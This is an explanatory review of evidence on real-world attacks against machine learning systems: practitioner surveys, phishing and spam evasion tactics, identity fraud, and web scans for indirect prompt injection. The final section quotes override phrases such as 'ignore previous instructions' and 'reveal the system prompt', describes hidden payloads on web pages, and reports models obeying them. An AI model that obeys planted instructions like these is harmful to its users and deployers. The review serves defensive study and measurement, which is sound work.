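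The two sides are partly describing different systems. The objection about feedback holds for a detector that only alerts administrators, but not for one that visibly drops traffic. An operator could block the address sending the probes, but the attacker in this study controls a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and would have other addresses. All six detectors were research systems that the team ran in its own laboratory, so the study is weaker evidence about products than the Gmail test.

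*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) describes a newer attack that needs no feedback from the model. It targets detectors for industrial networks, which usually summarise traffic over fixed time windows. An attacker who controls a device on the network can send some packets slightly earlier or later, so that they fall into a neighbouring window and change the summary. The attacker only has to guess how long each window is. In tests on two public traffic datasets, the attack weakened detection when a connection had enough packets to shift, and otherwise had almost no effect. A comparison attack that could query the model succeeded more often.

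Even researchers who think gradient attacks on these systems are unrealistic use them as a worst case. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) ran them against about 2,200 versions of a network intrusion detector. Small networks with around 30 features resisted the attacks better than larger ones trained on adversarial examples. They attribute part of this resistance to a component that blocks some of the gradient. The study tried only gradient attacks, and several early defences that hid the gradient failed once attackers used other search methods.

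### Cheap compared with what?

Predicting whether criminals will use an attack requires comparing the effort it takes with that of their other options. Nasr and colleagues accept that criminals usually have easier methods than gradient-based attacks, but argue that Gmail was an exception because fooling Magika took less work than disguising malware from a specialised scanner. That is a reason to fix the weakness, but not evidence that a criminal exploited it.

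Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued against prioritizing such attacks in a 2022 exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He said that computing an adversarial example is much easier than building a tool that produces many different malicious files with no common feature for defenders to block. He bet that Sophos would stop most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. Battista Biggio, co-author of *Wild Patterns*, replied that his group had never meant to beat a complete antivirus product, only to show that some designs were insecure.

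Berlin's argument applies best to criminals who send malware in bulk. Someone who needs one malicious file to reach one person may not care if the method stops working a few hours later.

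## What practitioners report

People who build and run ML systems know details that outside experimenters have to guess, such as who can query the model and where its training data comes from. Some also know whether anyone has attacked the system. Their reports about access are easier to trust than their reports about attacks, because they can look up their own settings but may not notice an attack.

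### Poisoning was the main fear

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft and reported the results in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Ten of the organisations were in cybersecurity, five in healthcare and four in government, and 18 had more than 1,000 employees. The team chose organisations that already used machine learning seriously, and included no start-ups. At each, they spoke to a developer who built the models and to someone responsible for security.

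Kumar and colleagues asked 28 organisations which of 11 attacks would affect them most. Poisoning got ten votes, model stealing six, and adversarial examples only two, although about half the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues counted were about evasion, the category that includes adversarial examples. Nobody chose an attack on the supply chain. The published votes add up to 29, one too many. The question was about harm, so the votes do not show which attacks were common. Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was posting abuse within a day.

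Few of these organisations had prepared for any of the attacks. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of the subject, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box," meaning infected computers and deceptive emails aimed at particular employees. Many analysts assumed that standard machine learning libraries had already been tested against attacks on ML systems.

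Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021). They recruited through their own contacts and databases of start-ups after two multinationals refused to take part following internal risk assessments. In interviews of about 40 minutes, each participant drew the steps of a machine learning project, marked where someone might attack it, and then discussed examples of attacks.

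Many participants did not separate attacks on machine learning from ordinary security. When asked about backdoors in the questionnaire, one thought of malicious Python packages. Another started with evasion and ended up talking about access keys. Seven of the 15 doubted that a real attacker would have the motive or the ability, and four thought the problem was somebody else's responsibility. One assumed that a poisoner would have to break into Google's cloud, although the attack would come through data that users upload.

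The confusion is partly reasonable. Six participants described products with several models or pipelines, and five drew the model as one part of a larger system. People who think about keys and packages notice ways to attack such a system that a paper about a single model leaves out. One participant, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen "common criminals doing semi-automated fraud" by exploiting weak points in AI systems or in company procedures. The same participant had not yet come across anyone committing such crime in a systematic, scientific way. These criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning.

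### Twenty-four incidents, five attacks on machine learning

Interviews with 15 people cannot show how common attacks are. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) tried to measure this with an anonymous questionnaire that 139 people completed. They recruited mostly by direct message in online communities for machine learning practitioners and did not pay respondents. Up to 35 respondents were academics with no industry experience, which may have lowered the number of reported attacks.

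The questionnaire asked whether respondents had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems, and 24 of them (17.3%) said yes. When asked to describe it, six described data breaches and four described other security incidents, such as intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Nine gave too little detail to classify, with answers such as "brute force attacks". The other five (3.6% of the sample) described an attack on machine learning.

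Three of the five cases were evasion. Two involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. In the third, job seekers sent spam to find out what an automated recruitment system rewarded. The other two cases were poisoning. The description of one was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

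Only the job seekers and the labellers are clear cases of deliberate attack, and neither group needed gradients. The labellers wrote the training labels, which gave them more access than outsiders have in most papers' threat models, but they needed no technical knowledge of the model.

The team also described several attacks without naming them and asked why each was or wasn't relevant. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning (14 replies) and evasion (11) was that outsiders could not reach the data. Others said the attack didn't apply to their use of machine learning, or that nobody would gain from it. To check that people were reading the descriptions, the team included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Respondents rated it clearly less relevant than the real ones, which is mild evidence that the other ratings are meaningful, though some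 still reported high concern about it.

A follow-up, *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), combined earlier and newly collected reports into a database of 32 incidents. Many happened because an organisation had ignored established good practice in security and privacy. The team found little research on good practice against direct attacks on a model, though restricting access may help. The database can't be used to estimate how often incidents occur, because nobody knows how many are missing from it.

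### What an outsider can reach

Practitioners may dismiss attacks because outsiders lack access. For *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and two colleagues asked 271 practitioners how much access outsiders have, and compared the answers with the assumptions of published attacks.

They recruited from April to July 2023 through social media, Slack communities, LinkedIn and personal contacts. Respondents had to work directly with models or data, and the team turned away people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT. About half (51.7%) had models in production. A third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees and 28% at companies with more than 1,000. Respondents answered 43 questions, mostly multiple choice, about a single project. They reported whether a third party could access the training data and the model's parameters,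 inputs and outputs, and how many outputs it could obtain.

In the most common situation, 32.8% of cases, anyone could send inputs and see outputs. The second most common, at 25.1%, was that outsiders had no access at all. In another 7.4%, outsiders could send inputs but couldn't see the results.

The team took the assumptions of published research from literature surveys. The table lists them beside the answers for the six attacks. The sixth, attribute inference, is an attempt to infer facts about the training data from the model's parameters.

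| Attack | What papers assume | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | The attacker alters 10–30% of the training data (13 of 16 papers) or more (the other 3) | 6.6% open their training data to outsiders. 30.3% use no public data, 20.4% take less than 10% from public sources, and at most 10.7% take 10–30% |
| Backdoor | The attacker alters 10–30% of the training data (20 of 32 papers) or less (12), and usually submits the trigger later | 4.7% open both training data and inputs to outsiders. 48.1% adapt a model that someone else trained |
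| Evasion, white-box | The attacker knows the model's parameters and can submit inputs | 4.1% allow both |
| Evasion, black-box | The attacker submits inputs, and needs 100–1,000 queries in 8 of 11 papers | 34.6% accept inputs from outsiders. 4.8% set a limit of 100–1,000 queries |
| Model stealing | The attacker submits inputs and sees outputs, and needs at least 1,000 queries in 26 of 40 papers | 35.3% allow both. 24.1% allow at least 1,000 queries |
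| Membership inference | The attacker submits inputs and sees outputs, usually one of each per record | 37.3% allow both |
| Attribute inference | The attacker reads the model's parameters | 4.8% allow it |

All six threat models in the table match some real systems. The study also concludes that research often overestimates what attackers can do, especially how much training data they can alter and how many queries they can make.

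Both conclusions are about access. The table covers an attacker's knowledge and capabilities, two of the four parts of a threat model, but doesn't show whether anybody wanted to attack these systems or tried to. The percentages probably understate access, because they are shares of all 271 respondents, a quarter of whom left at least one of the main access questions blank. They also count only systems open to anyone. The questionnaire had a separate answer for controlled access, meant for employees and clients, which leaves out criminals who become clients.

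### Training data

The study estimated how much training data an attacker could alter by asking respondents how much of their data came from public sources. This gives an upper limit, because a company that takes half its data from the web is not exposing that entire half to any one attacker. Few respondents took 10–30% of their data from public sources, and those who took more were unlikely to face an attacker who controlled all of it, so attacks that need to alter 10–30% of the data look unrealistic for most of these systems. The study recommends more work on attacks that alter less than 10%, and some existing attacks need under 3%.

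The gap in the middle may be partly an artifact of the questionnaire. As printed, it has no answer option between 15% and 25%, so the study's count of respondents in the 10–30% range is an estimate.

Restricting access to training data does not remove the risk of tampering, because an attacker could alter public data before a company collects it. Of the respondents who said outsiders could not reach their training data, 47.1% used no public data, but at least 42% took some of it from public sources. Fine-tuning, which means training a ready-made model further on one's own data, carries a similar risk. The model may already contain a backdoor, so the attacker needs no access to the company's data. About half the respondents fine-tuned models, but only 12 of the 32 backdoor papers covered this.

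### Queries and features

The figures on queries are easy to misread. Only 4.8% of respondents set a limit of 100 to 1,000 queries, the range that most papers on black-box evasion need. But an attack that takes 1,000 queries also works against a system with a higher limit or none:

```
No outside queries:       36.5%
Fewer than 100:           15.6%
At least 100:             4.8 + 7.4 + 1.1 + 15.6 = 28.9%
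At least 1,000:           7.4 + 1.1 + 15.6       = 24.1%
No answer:                19.1%
```

Cutting an attack from 1,000 queries to 100 would therefore expose only about 5% more of these systems. Cutting it well below 100 could expose up to another 15.6%, depending on each system's exact limit, so the study estimates that a black-box attack with fewer than 100 queries could target between 28.8% and 44.4% of its respondents' models. The number of queries an attack needs makes no difference for the 36.5% that accept no outside queries.

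The comparison also mixes two different counts. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues' conference slides, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024), label the figures from the evasion papers as queries per attacked input, but the questionnaire asked how many outputs a third party could obtain during the whole time the model was available. A limit of 1,000 might therefore be enough to disguise one phishing page but not a hundred. The mismatch between research and practice is more convincing for model stealing, where the two counts are closer because an attacker has to copy a model only once.

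More than half the respondents worked with 10 to 1,000 features per input, and few had inputs as large as the photographs common in research. For 50 features, the two-sided gradient estimate from the previous section takes only 100 queries, so a low query limit protects such a model less than one would expect from papers about images. But a small step also has less effect when there are fewer features. The study found no relationship between input size and the number of queries allowed. The most common combinations were small inputs with fewer than ten queries, which would stop even the version of the attack that needs the fewest queries.

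Researchers have done little work on two of the settings that practitioners described. In one, outsiders can submit inputs but never see the outputs, so an attacker has to rely on a substitute model. In the other, which covers roughly 9% of respondents, outsiders can see outputs but can't choose the inputs, and most methods for stealing a model depend on choosing inputs.

Neither respondents' knowledge of AI security nor the size of their company had a statistically significant relationship with how open their systems were. The study suggests that openness depends on something it did not measure, such as the business model. That seems likely, because a company that sells predictions has to show them to its customers.

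The study gives a margin of error of about 6%, but that assumes a random sample. The participants were volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America, whom the team reached where people interested in the subject gather. The table is therefore a better guide to which kinds of access are common or rare than to the exact percentages.

### How a broad question produces a large number

Commercial surveys often report much more alarming results. According to VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising*, the research and advisory company Gartner found that 41% of organisations had experienced "some form of AI security incident", which is a broad category. Of the incidents reported, 60% were data compromises by someone inside the organisation, and 27% were malicious attacks on its AI infrastructure. If each organisation had reported one incident, about 11% of all organisations would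 have suffered a malicious attack (27% of 41%). Even that figure could include a break-in at a server that happened to run a model.

In a survey of 139 practitioners, one in six said they had seen their AI systems circumvented. When asked for descriptions, fewer than one in 25 of all respondents described an attack on machine learning, and some of those might have been accidents. The first figure would look alarming on its own, and a company that sells protection against AI attacks has little reason to ask for descriptions.

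### Language models and agents

The 2023 figures should not be applied to products built on language models. The survey left out people who worked only with such products, and it did not ask what tools a model could use or whether it would follow instructions hidden in a document. A public chatbot has to accept text from users and show them its answers, which mostly removes the main barrier practitioners mentioned in 2022, that outsiders could not reach the system. If the chatbot requires a login, a respondent might still have ticked "under access control", and the table would not have counted it as open.

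Newer surveys haven't filled this gap well. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni board. Respondents with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no significant difference. With only 12 respondents, one or two different answers could have changed the result, and the survey does not measure how often attacks happen.

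Other evidence suggests that attention has shifted to language models and agents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) reports that they are now involved in a large share of all AI incidents in the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, though many of these incidents are not attacks. The paper also notes that there is no standard for reporting security incidents that involve agents, so two companies hit by the same attack might describe it differently. Rankings of risks record what experts consider important, as the votes in Kumar's interviews did. One example is the 2026 list from the security organisation OWASP, which *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) describes as a community-expert ranking.

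These surveys therefore cannot show whether attacks on language model products are more common than the older attacks were. It is clearer that access has changed in the attacker's favour.

### Attacks that surveys miss

Some attacks go unnoticed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists model theft and manipulated inputs among the incidents with no clear way to detect them or trace who was responsible. Someone who copies a model or tests whether a record was in its training data sends ordinary queries, and nothing breaks. None of the five attacks in the 2022 survey was of this kind, which could mean that such attacks were rare or that nobody saw them. In the 2023 survey, people rated on a scale of 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack, but their answers spread so evenly around 50 that the team could not use them.

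Some attacks stay secret, as companies may have legal or commercial reasons not to disclose them. The two multinationals that refused to take part in the 2021 interviews might have had more to report than the start-ups that agreed. One person declined the 2022 survey, citing confidentiality, and some of the replies that were too vague to classify may have been deliberately so. Anonymity makes it easier to disclose attacks, but it also prevents others from checking the accounts.

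Respondents may also not know the terms. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, cites a study by Boenisch and colleagues in which 24% of practitioners had never heard of any of four common types of attack, including evasion and poisoning. The 2022 survey avoided some of this problem by describing attacks instead of naming them, but respondents still misclassified them. When asked about membership inference, one respondent gave an example of evasion, in which users posted trial comments to learn what would trigger the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared the results so that others could get past them.

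Ordinary faults can also look like attacks. Another respondent described a case resembling poisoning, in which one family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. A badly configured filter had caused the problem, and no attacker was involved.

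## What defenders' logs show about spam and phishing

Practitioners can report only the attacks they noticed, but a deployed filter's logs also include inputs that nobody examined. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the logs of a commercial phishing detector for adversarial examples. They also described how Facebook stops spam, and one co-author was from Facebook's parent company, Meta.

### Facebook's four layers

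Research on spam usually assumes a single classifier that reads a post, blocks or allows it, and shows the author the decision. At Facebook, a spam post has to get past four layers of defense, and only the last one classifies its content.

| Layer | What it checks | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Whether a program is acting instead of a person | Bots, scripts |
| Access | Whether the user obtained the account or permission legitimately | Fake and stolen accounts, stolen access tokens |
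| Activity | Whether the account behaves like an ordinary user's | Spam, fake engagement, bulk copying of data |
| Application | Whether the content breaks the rules | Nudity, hate speech, terrorism |

The activity layer works because spammers have to post a lot to make money. Few people who see an advertisement for counterfeit sunglasses buy a pair, so each post earns very little. Posting so often makes the account stand out, whatever its pictures look like. A spammer who posts rarely and imitates an ordinary user may get through, but Apruzzese and colleagues expect few to bother, because this takes a lot of effort and each post still earns little. Most of the violations that reach the application layer, which contains the deep learning models that researchers usually attack, are small in scale and come from real users.

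Facebook does not normally reveal which layer stopped a post, so a spammer can learn little about the model from a blocked post. Suppose a spammer alters an image and Facebook blocks the post. If the access layer blocked it because of the account, Facebook would have blocked every version of the image, and the spammer might wrongly conclude that the alteration made no difference to the model.

A post may also stay up even though the classifier detected that its image was malicious. When a layer classifies something as malicious, a separate component decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, require a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs) or wait and see.

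A spammer could avoid queries by preparing an image against a substitute model and posting it once, but the post would still have to pass the other three layers. Apruzzese and colleagues give no figures for how much each layer stops or how often spammers alter their content. They explain why a query-based attack would be hard on Facebook, but this doesn't prove that nobody has tried one.

### One month of uncertain phishing pages

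The phishing study's detector combined several image classifiers, which did tasks such as recognising logos and finding login forms. It gave each page a confidence score, blocked or allowed the page automatically if the score was clear, and otherwise passed it to human analysts. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The team limited its search to the 40 domains that phishers imitated most.

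Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of pages the detector could not classify confidently, and stopped when they had found 100 possible adversarial examples, after about 4,600 pages. The other pages were hard to classify for ordinary reasons, such as a company's new logo.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
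| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images, overlaid or in a grid | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking part of the page | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used several tactics. Many of the tactics stop software from reading the company's name in the page's image, something phishers have done for decades. None of the tactics requires gradients or any knowledge of the model.

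These tactics may have a drawback, because a person can notice a blurred logo or an odd background. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) used pages from this collection, including examples of both, in a study of how people perceive such pages. A change too small to see would avoid this risk, so a phisher has some reason to want a gradient-based attack.

### What the search would have missed

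The study covered only pages the detector was unsure about. A very successful attack would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never reach an analyst. The researchers also chose the 100 pages by eye, and people can't see the tiny pixel changes that a typical gradient-based attack makes, so the search could have missed those attacks too.

The study is good evidence that phishers use simple tactics, but much weaker evidence that they use nothing else. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that phishers used gradients but cannot prove it. They doubt it mainly because low-effort tactics work, so a sensible attacker would choose them. This is a plausible inference about attackers' choices, but the logs did not record it.

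An attacker can also make a detector confidently wrong without using gradients. Some visual detectors take a screenshot about two seconds after opening a page. Yuan, Rado and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *I can't recognize (yet)* by making the logo appear gradually, so that the screenshot caught only part of it. When only a quarter of the logo was visible, the detection rates of two leading research detectors fell from 100% to zero. These detectors treat a page as harmless if they recognise no known brand, so they would not mark it as uncertain. This was a laboratory test, but researchers who work with a security company told the team that the company faces similar problems in practice.

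### Starting from known phishing pages

One way around the first problem is to collect known phishing pages and see which ones detectors miss. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, using 451,514 pages reported between July 2021 and July 2023. They ran seven research detectors and reviewed 6,000 misses by hand, 1,000 from each of six detectors.

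For the four detectors that rely on logos, visible differences such as a missing logo, a new background or added text accounted for 35% to 76% of the misses the team reviewed. This broadly supports the earlier study, although not every difference was deliberate. Outdated logos were the largest category for one detector, Phishpedia, at 19.4%, and a phisher may have copied an old page. When the team gave Phishpedia more versions of the logos it was meant to detect, its detection rate for those brands rose from 74% to 88%.

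Other misses had logos that looked almost right but scored below 0.83, the similarity Phishpedia needs to recognise a logo. Of 206 such misses, 190 scored between 0.6 and 0.83. Ji and colleagues say this could indicate adversarial manipulation. It is the strongest hint in these studies that phishers use more refined attacks, but it is still weak, because every miss of this kind has to score below the threshold and a careless copy could easily score in that range. Phishers also had little reason to tune their pages against research detectors.

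The team then tested what a phisher would gain from a gradient-based attack. They paired companies' real pages with misspelled web addresses, such as "facebook" spelled with zeros. Phishpedia caught 68% of these pages. It still caught 58% to 61% after three standard gradient-based attacks on the logo, but only 11% after the team removed the logo. Similarly, *TraceScope* (2026) reports that existing visual detectors caught at most about 12% of real phishing pages without logos.

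### Emails that passed every filter

Ji and colleagues used research detectors, whose misses may differ from those of commercial products. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* (2025), Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that got past the products protecting five companies in the travel industry. The companies receive more than 60 million emails a month, and their filters remove 17% of them. Staff report about 14,000 of the remaining messages each month as suspicious. Between January and October 2024, experts confirmed that 5,181 of the reported messages were malicious.

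About half of these messages contained no link or other web content. Many were plain-text fraud, such as a fake demand for an overdue payment, so a link scanner has nothing to check. Another 1,551 led to a working fake login page, which in 1,137 cases imitated a login page of one of the five companies.

The most common defence of these fake pages was to keep scanners out. In 943 of 1,267 messages aimed at stealing passwords (74%), the page was behind Cloudflare Turnstile, a free service that many legitimate websites use to block bots. A scanner that fails Turnstile's test never receives the fake page, so a model that analyses pages has nothing to score. *PhishLumos* (2025) found similar obstacles among phishing addresses collected by Japan's national computer emergency team. Of the cases where automated tools could not retrieve clear phishing content, 38.8% involved deceptive redirects or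 cloaking (showing scanners something harmless), and in another 37.6% the site was unreachable or blocked the scanner.

Some attackers did target the analysis itself:

- At least 270 messages had many blank lines and a long random text after the fraudulent request, which can dilute the signs that a filter looks for.
- In 35 messages, a QR code contained stray characters before the web address. Phones ignored them and opened the link, but two of the three leading email security products that the team tested missed it.
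- On 167 pages, a script shifted every colour by 4 degrees on the colour wheel. This is barely visible and might defeat a tool that compares screenshots.

The colour shift is this study's closest match to a textbook adversarial example, because it is small and leaves the page looking the same to a person. But a gradient-based attack would calculate a different change for each page, and these pages all shifted colours by the same 4 degrees. The shift looks more like a trick that someone wrote once and others copied.

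These attackers were also more patient than Facebook's spammers. Half of the fake pages' domains had been registered at least 24 days before the messages arrived, probably because filters distrust new domains. The typical domain appeared in only one reported message. Careful, low-volume attacks may be worthwhile because one company password can be worth much more than one view of a spam post. Such attacks are also overrepresented in the sample, since filters stop bulk campaigns more easily.

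This selection may explain why another study reached a less alarming conclusion. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) examined 1,300 phishing kits, ready-made packages for setting up fake pages. Most used simple, predictable methods, and their ways of avoiding detection had hardly changed over the years. Some of these kits are easy for filters to catch, whereas the emails Boulila and colleagues studied had all got through.

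The study leaves out any message that fooled both the filters and the person who received it. The researchers also could not inspect the commercial products, so they do not know which tactic got a given message through.

### Spam, images and malware

Collections of spam and scam messages contain similar tricks. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) examined 386 phishing emails by hand and found that 47% put their main text in an image, where a text filter may not read it. *BitAbuse* (2025) gathered 262,258 scam emails that people reported to a website between 2017 and 2022, and lists many spellings of common words that use look-alike characters, such as "your" with Greek letters. *ReCAST* (2026) lists tricks used in Chinese text messages, such as splitting a character into its parts or replacing a word with one that sounds the same.

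Language models have made it easier to vary a message. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes a study of emails from February 2022 to April 2025 that the security company carried out with two universities. The researchers estimated that by the end of that period, AI wrote about half of all spam and 14% of emails impersonating business contacts. Attackers used language models partly to polish their text and partly to produce several versions of the same message. For email text, this makes it much easier to produce many attacks with no common feature to block, which Konstantin Berlin of Sophos had considered the hard part of evasion. The researchers could not tell which messages an attacker had varied specifically to beat a filter.

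Simple changes also work against commercial image filters. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) showed that basic transformations got harmful images past three moderation services without gradients, a substitute model or knowledge of the services. This was an experiment, so it doesn't show how often users try such changes. Nasr and colleagues, writing about malware, said there were very few cases of real attackers using gradient-based attacks to cause harm in a production system. They based this on known cases, not a search of Gmail's logs.

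### Faces and identity documents

Banks that open accounts online often ask a new customer to photograph an identity document and then look into the camera. Software compares the two faces, and a liveness check tries to confirm that a real person is present. Evidence about attacks on these systems comes mostly from case reports, which do not include the number of failed attempts.

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways to get a fake document past an identity check. In a presentation attack, the fraudster holds a physical fake in front of the camera. In an injection attack, they feed a manipulated image directly into the software, bypassing the camera. One operator sold fake licences for about $15 each that could pass checks on major platforms. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) describes fraudsters using live face swaps and cloned voices to get past liveness checks.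 The Monetary Authority of Singapore reported in 2025 that deepfakes had already caused financial losses, according to *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026).

Researchers have studied a more elaborate attack, searching for "master faces" that each match a large share of the population. A fraudster who has a photo of the victim doesn't need one, because face-swapping software produces a face that resembles the victim. The model that compares faces may therefore be working correctly. The failure is in the liveness check or the camera feed, and the fraudster can exploit it without knowing anything about the bank's models. The fraudster has the same goal as the attacker in research on fooling face recognition, but uses a different strategy and attacks a different part of the system.

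## What scans of the web find aimed at language models

An attacker who wants to mislead an AI assistant through a web page has to publish the attack, so researchers can look for it without waiting for a victim to report it. They search the text and code of pages for indirect prompt injection, and several teams published their results in 2026.

### Searching billions of pages

The two largest searches used Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages every month. Running a language model over all of it would cost too much, so researchers begin by matching phrases. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) took phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" from earlier research and news reports, then swapped in alternatives for each part ("forget" for "ignore", "commands" for "instructions"). This gave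 them 3,963 phrases, which their program searched for in a single pass through each page.

A match may be harmless, because an article that explains an attack contains the same words as the attack. Google published its own scan in April 2026 and found that most matches came from research papers, educational blog posts and security articles. Sewani describes the same problem at the security company Forcepoint in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Somebody has to check whether the text is hidden on the page, and whether it is meant for an AI or quoted as an example.

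Google used its own language model, Gemini, to assess what the suspicious text was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people then reviewed the results. Khodayari and colleagues checked their matches without a model. They saved 1,000 characters around each match, noted whether it was in a comment, a code sample or a metadata field, and grouped similar matches. Two reviewers judged the groups, then checked the unresolved matches one by one. They kept 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl and rejected the other 57%.

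They also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for computers connected to the internet, and kept 3,312 of the 3,346 matches. They may have kept so many partly because they accepted every match in the headers, which are lines a server sends ahead of a page and browsers don't display. Their reason, that nobody writes a tutorial in a header, is sensible, but header matches make up 7,887 of the 15,387 instances they call confirmed, so the manual checks apply to fewer than half.

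### Fifteen thousand instances, far fewer authors

Those 15,387 instances were on 11,722 pages. The archive pages alone give a rate:

```
Pages: about 9,700 of 1.2 billion = 8 in a million
Sites: 285 of 24.8 million        = 11 in a million
```

The instances are also repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 templates, and 54 of these cover 95% of the instances. The most common template, which tells the model to return random numbers, accounts for 3,504 instances. Another, which tells the model to send the user to a different site, accounts for 1,262, all from one site.

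One template, an instruction to return a fixed phrase indefinitely, appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 affected sites. An instruction in a header named X-LLM appears on 1,017 sites. The two are probably the same instruction, and a single operator or one piece of shared software may have put it on about half of the affected sites. The number of instances, or even of sites, is therefore a poor measure of how many people are placing these instructions.

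About 80% of the instances came from the site's own operator. Most of the rest came from material that others supply to a platform, such as job advertisements. Comments by ordinary users accounted for only 1.4%.

About 70% of the instances are in parts of a page that a browser never displays, including headers, comments and metadata. In January 2026 the team opened the pages that held the other 4,608. They found 236 instructions in plain view and 2,703 that were concealed, for example by matching the text to the background. Another 1,583 had disappeared since the October 2025 snapshot. The team also counted text as concealed if its contrast fell below the minimum in accessibility guidelines, so some of these instructions may only be hard to read.

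Text that people can't see may not reach a model either, because a program that extracts a page's text for an assistant normally discards the headers and comments.

### Mostly site owners and pranksters

| Purpose | Example | Instances | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoil the model's output | Print the word "cabbage" five million times | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data | Do not train on this text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
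| Expose bots | Begin the job application with "I AM A BOT" | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Drop the current task and do another | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote something | Write only a positive review | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal information | Reveal the system prompt | 13 | 10 |

The rows overlap because one instruction can have several purposes. Khodayari and colleagues classify spoiling, promotion and theft as offensive purposes, and protection and exposing bots as defensive ones.

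The offensive and defensive categories overlap. Of the 2,042 sites, 1,864 try to spoil output and 1,795 try to protect content, so at least 1,617 must do both (1,864 + 1,795 − 2,042). Much of the "offensive" text is therefore probably defensive too, meant to make pages useless to companies that collect text to train models. One site tells the model to return random numbers, then declares that anyone who trains on the site gives up their intellectual property.

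Like the attacker in research on indirect injection, these people put text where a model may read it and need no access to the model, but their goals are mostly different. Agent benchmarks concentrate on hijacking tools and taking information, but only 13 of the 15,387 instances are attempts to extract information, and 157 contain destructive commands, such as one to delete a database. More than half are attempts to disrupt the model's work, and Iyer and colleagues found no public benchmark for that aim.

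### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether these instructions work. They randomly chose 100 different instructions, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise the page. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials, and the team read all the answers.

| Form of the page | Model obeyed | Model failed to answer properly |
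|---|---|---|
| Plain text, formatting removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Complete server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

On plain text, three small models, with at most eight billion parameters, obeyed in about 24 of 300 trials (8%). Larger and commercial models obeyed 2.4% to 3.4% of the time. The team's explanation is that code marks a passage as part of a comment or an invisible block, whereas in plain text the passage looks like any other sentence.

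Some of the apparent resistance came from pages too long for the model to process, but leaving out those failed trials raises the rate only to about 1.4% for HTML and about 0.3% for complete responses. The plain-text rate might also be too low, because removing the formatting should have removed any instruction in a header or comment. Some of the 100 may therefore never have reached the model in that form.

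The two commercial models flagged an injection in a quarter of their trials, and the small models did so in about 5%. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection but still obeyed it, for example by switching to German.

As a rough estimate, an assistant that summarised random web pages as plain text would meet an instruction on 8 pages in a million and obey 3.9% of those instructions, or about one for every three million pages read. But assistants don't read pages at random, and someone who wants an assistant to visit a page can push it up the search results. The trials also tested summarising, where the worst outcome is a bad summary, so they provide little evidence about agents that can spend money.

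### Google's scan and the security companies' cases

Google's scan also found little serious crime. Many instructions were harmless pranks, such as an invisible order to change the assistant's tone. Some authors wanted AI summaries to include useful context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business. One promotional text looked like the output of an automated marketing tool. Some sites tried to keep AI agents away, and one lured them to a page that streams endless text.

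A few instructions were meant to steal data, but Google describes the example it gives as a website author's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers published in 2025. Several sites carried commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, but Google considered them unlikely to work.

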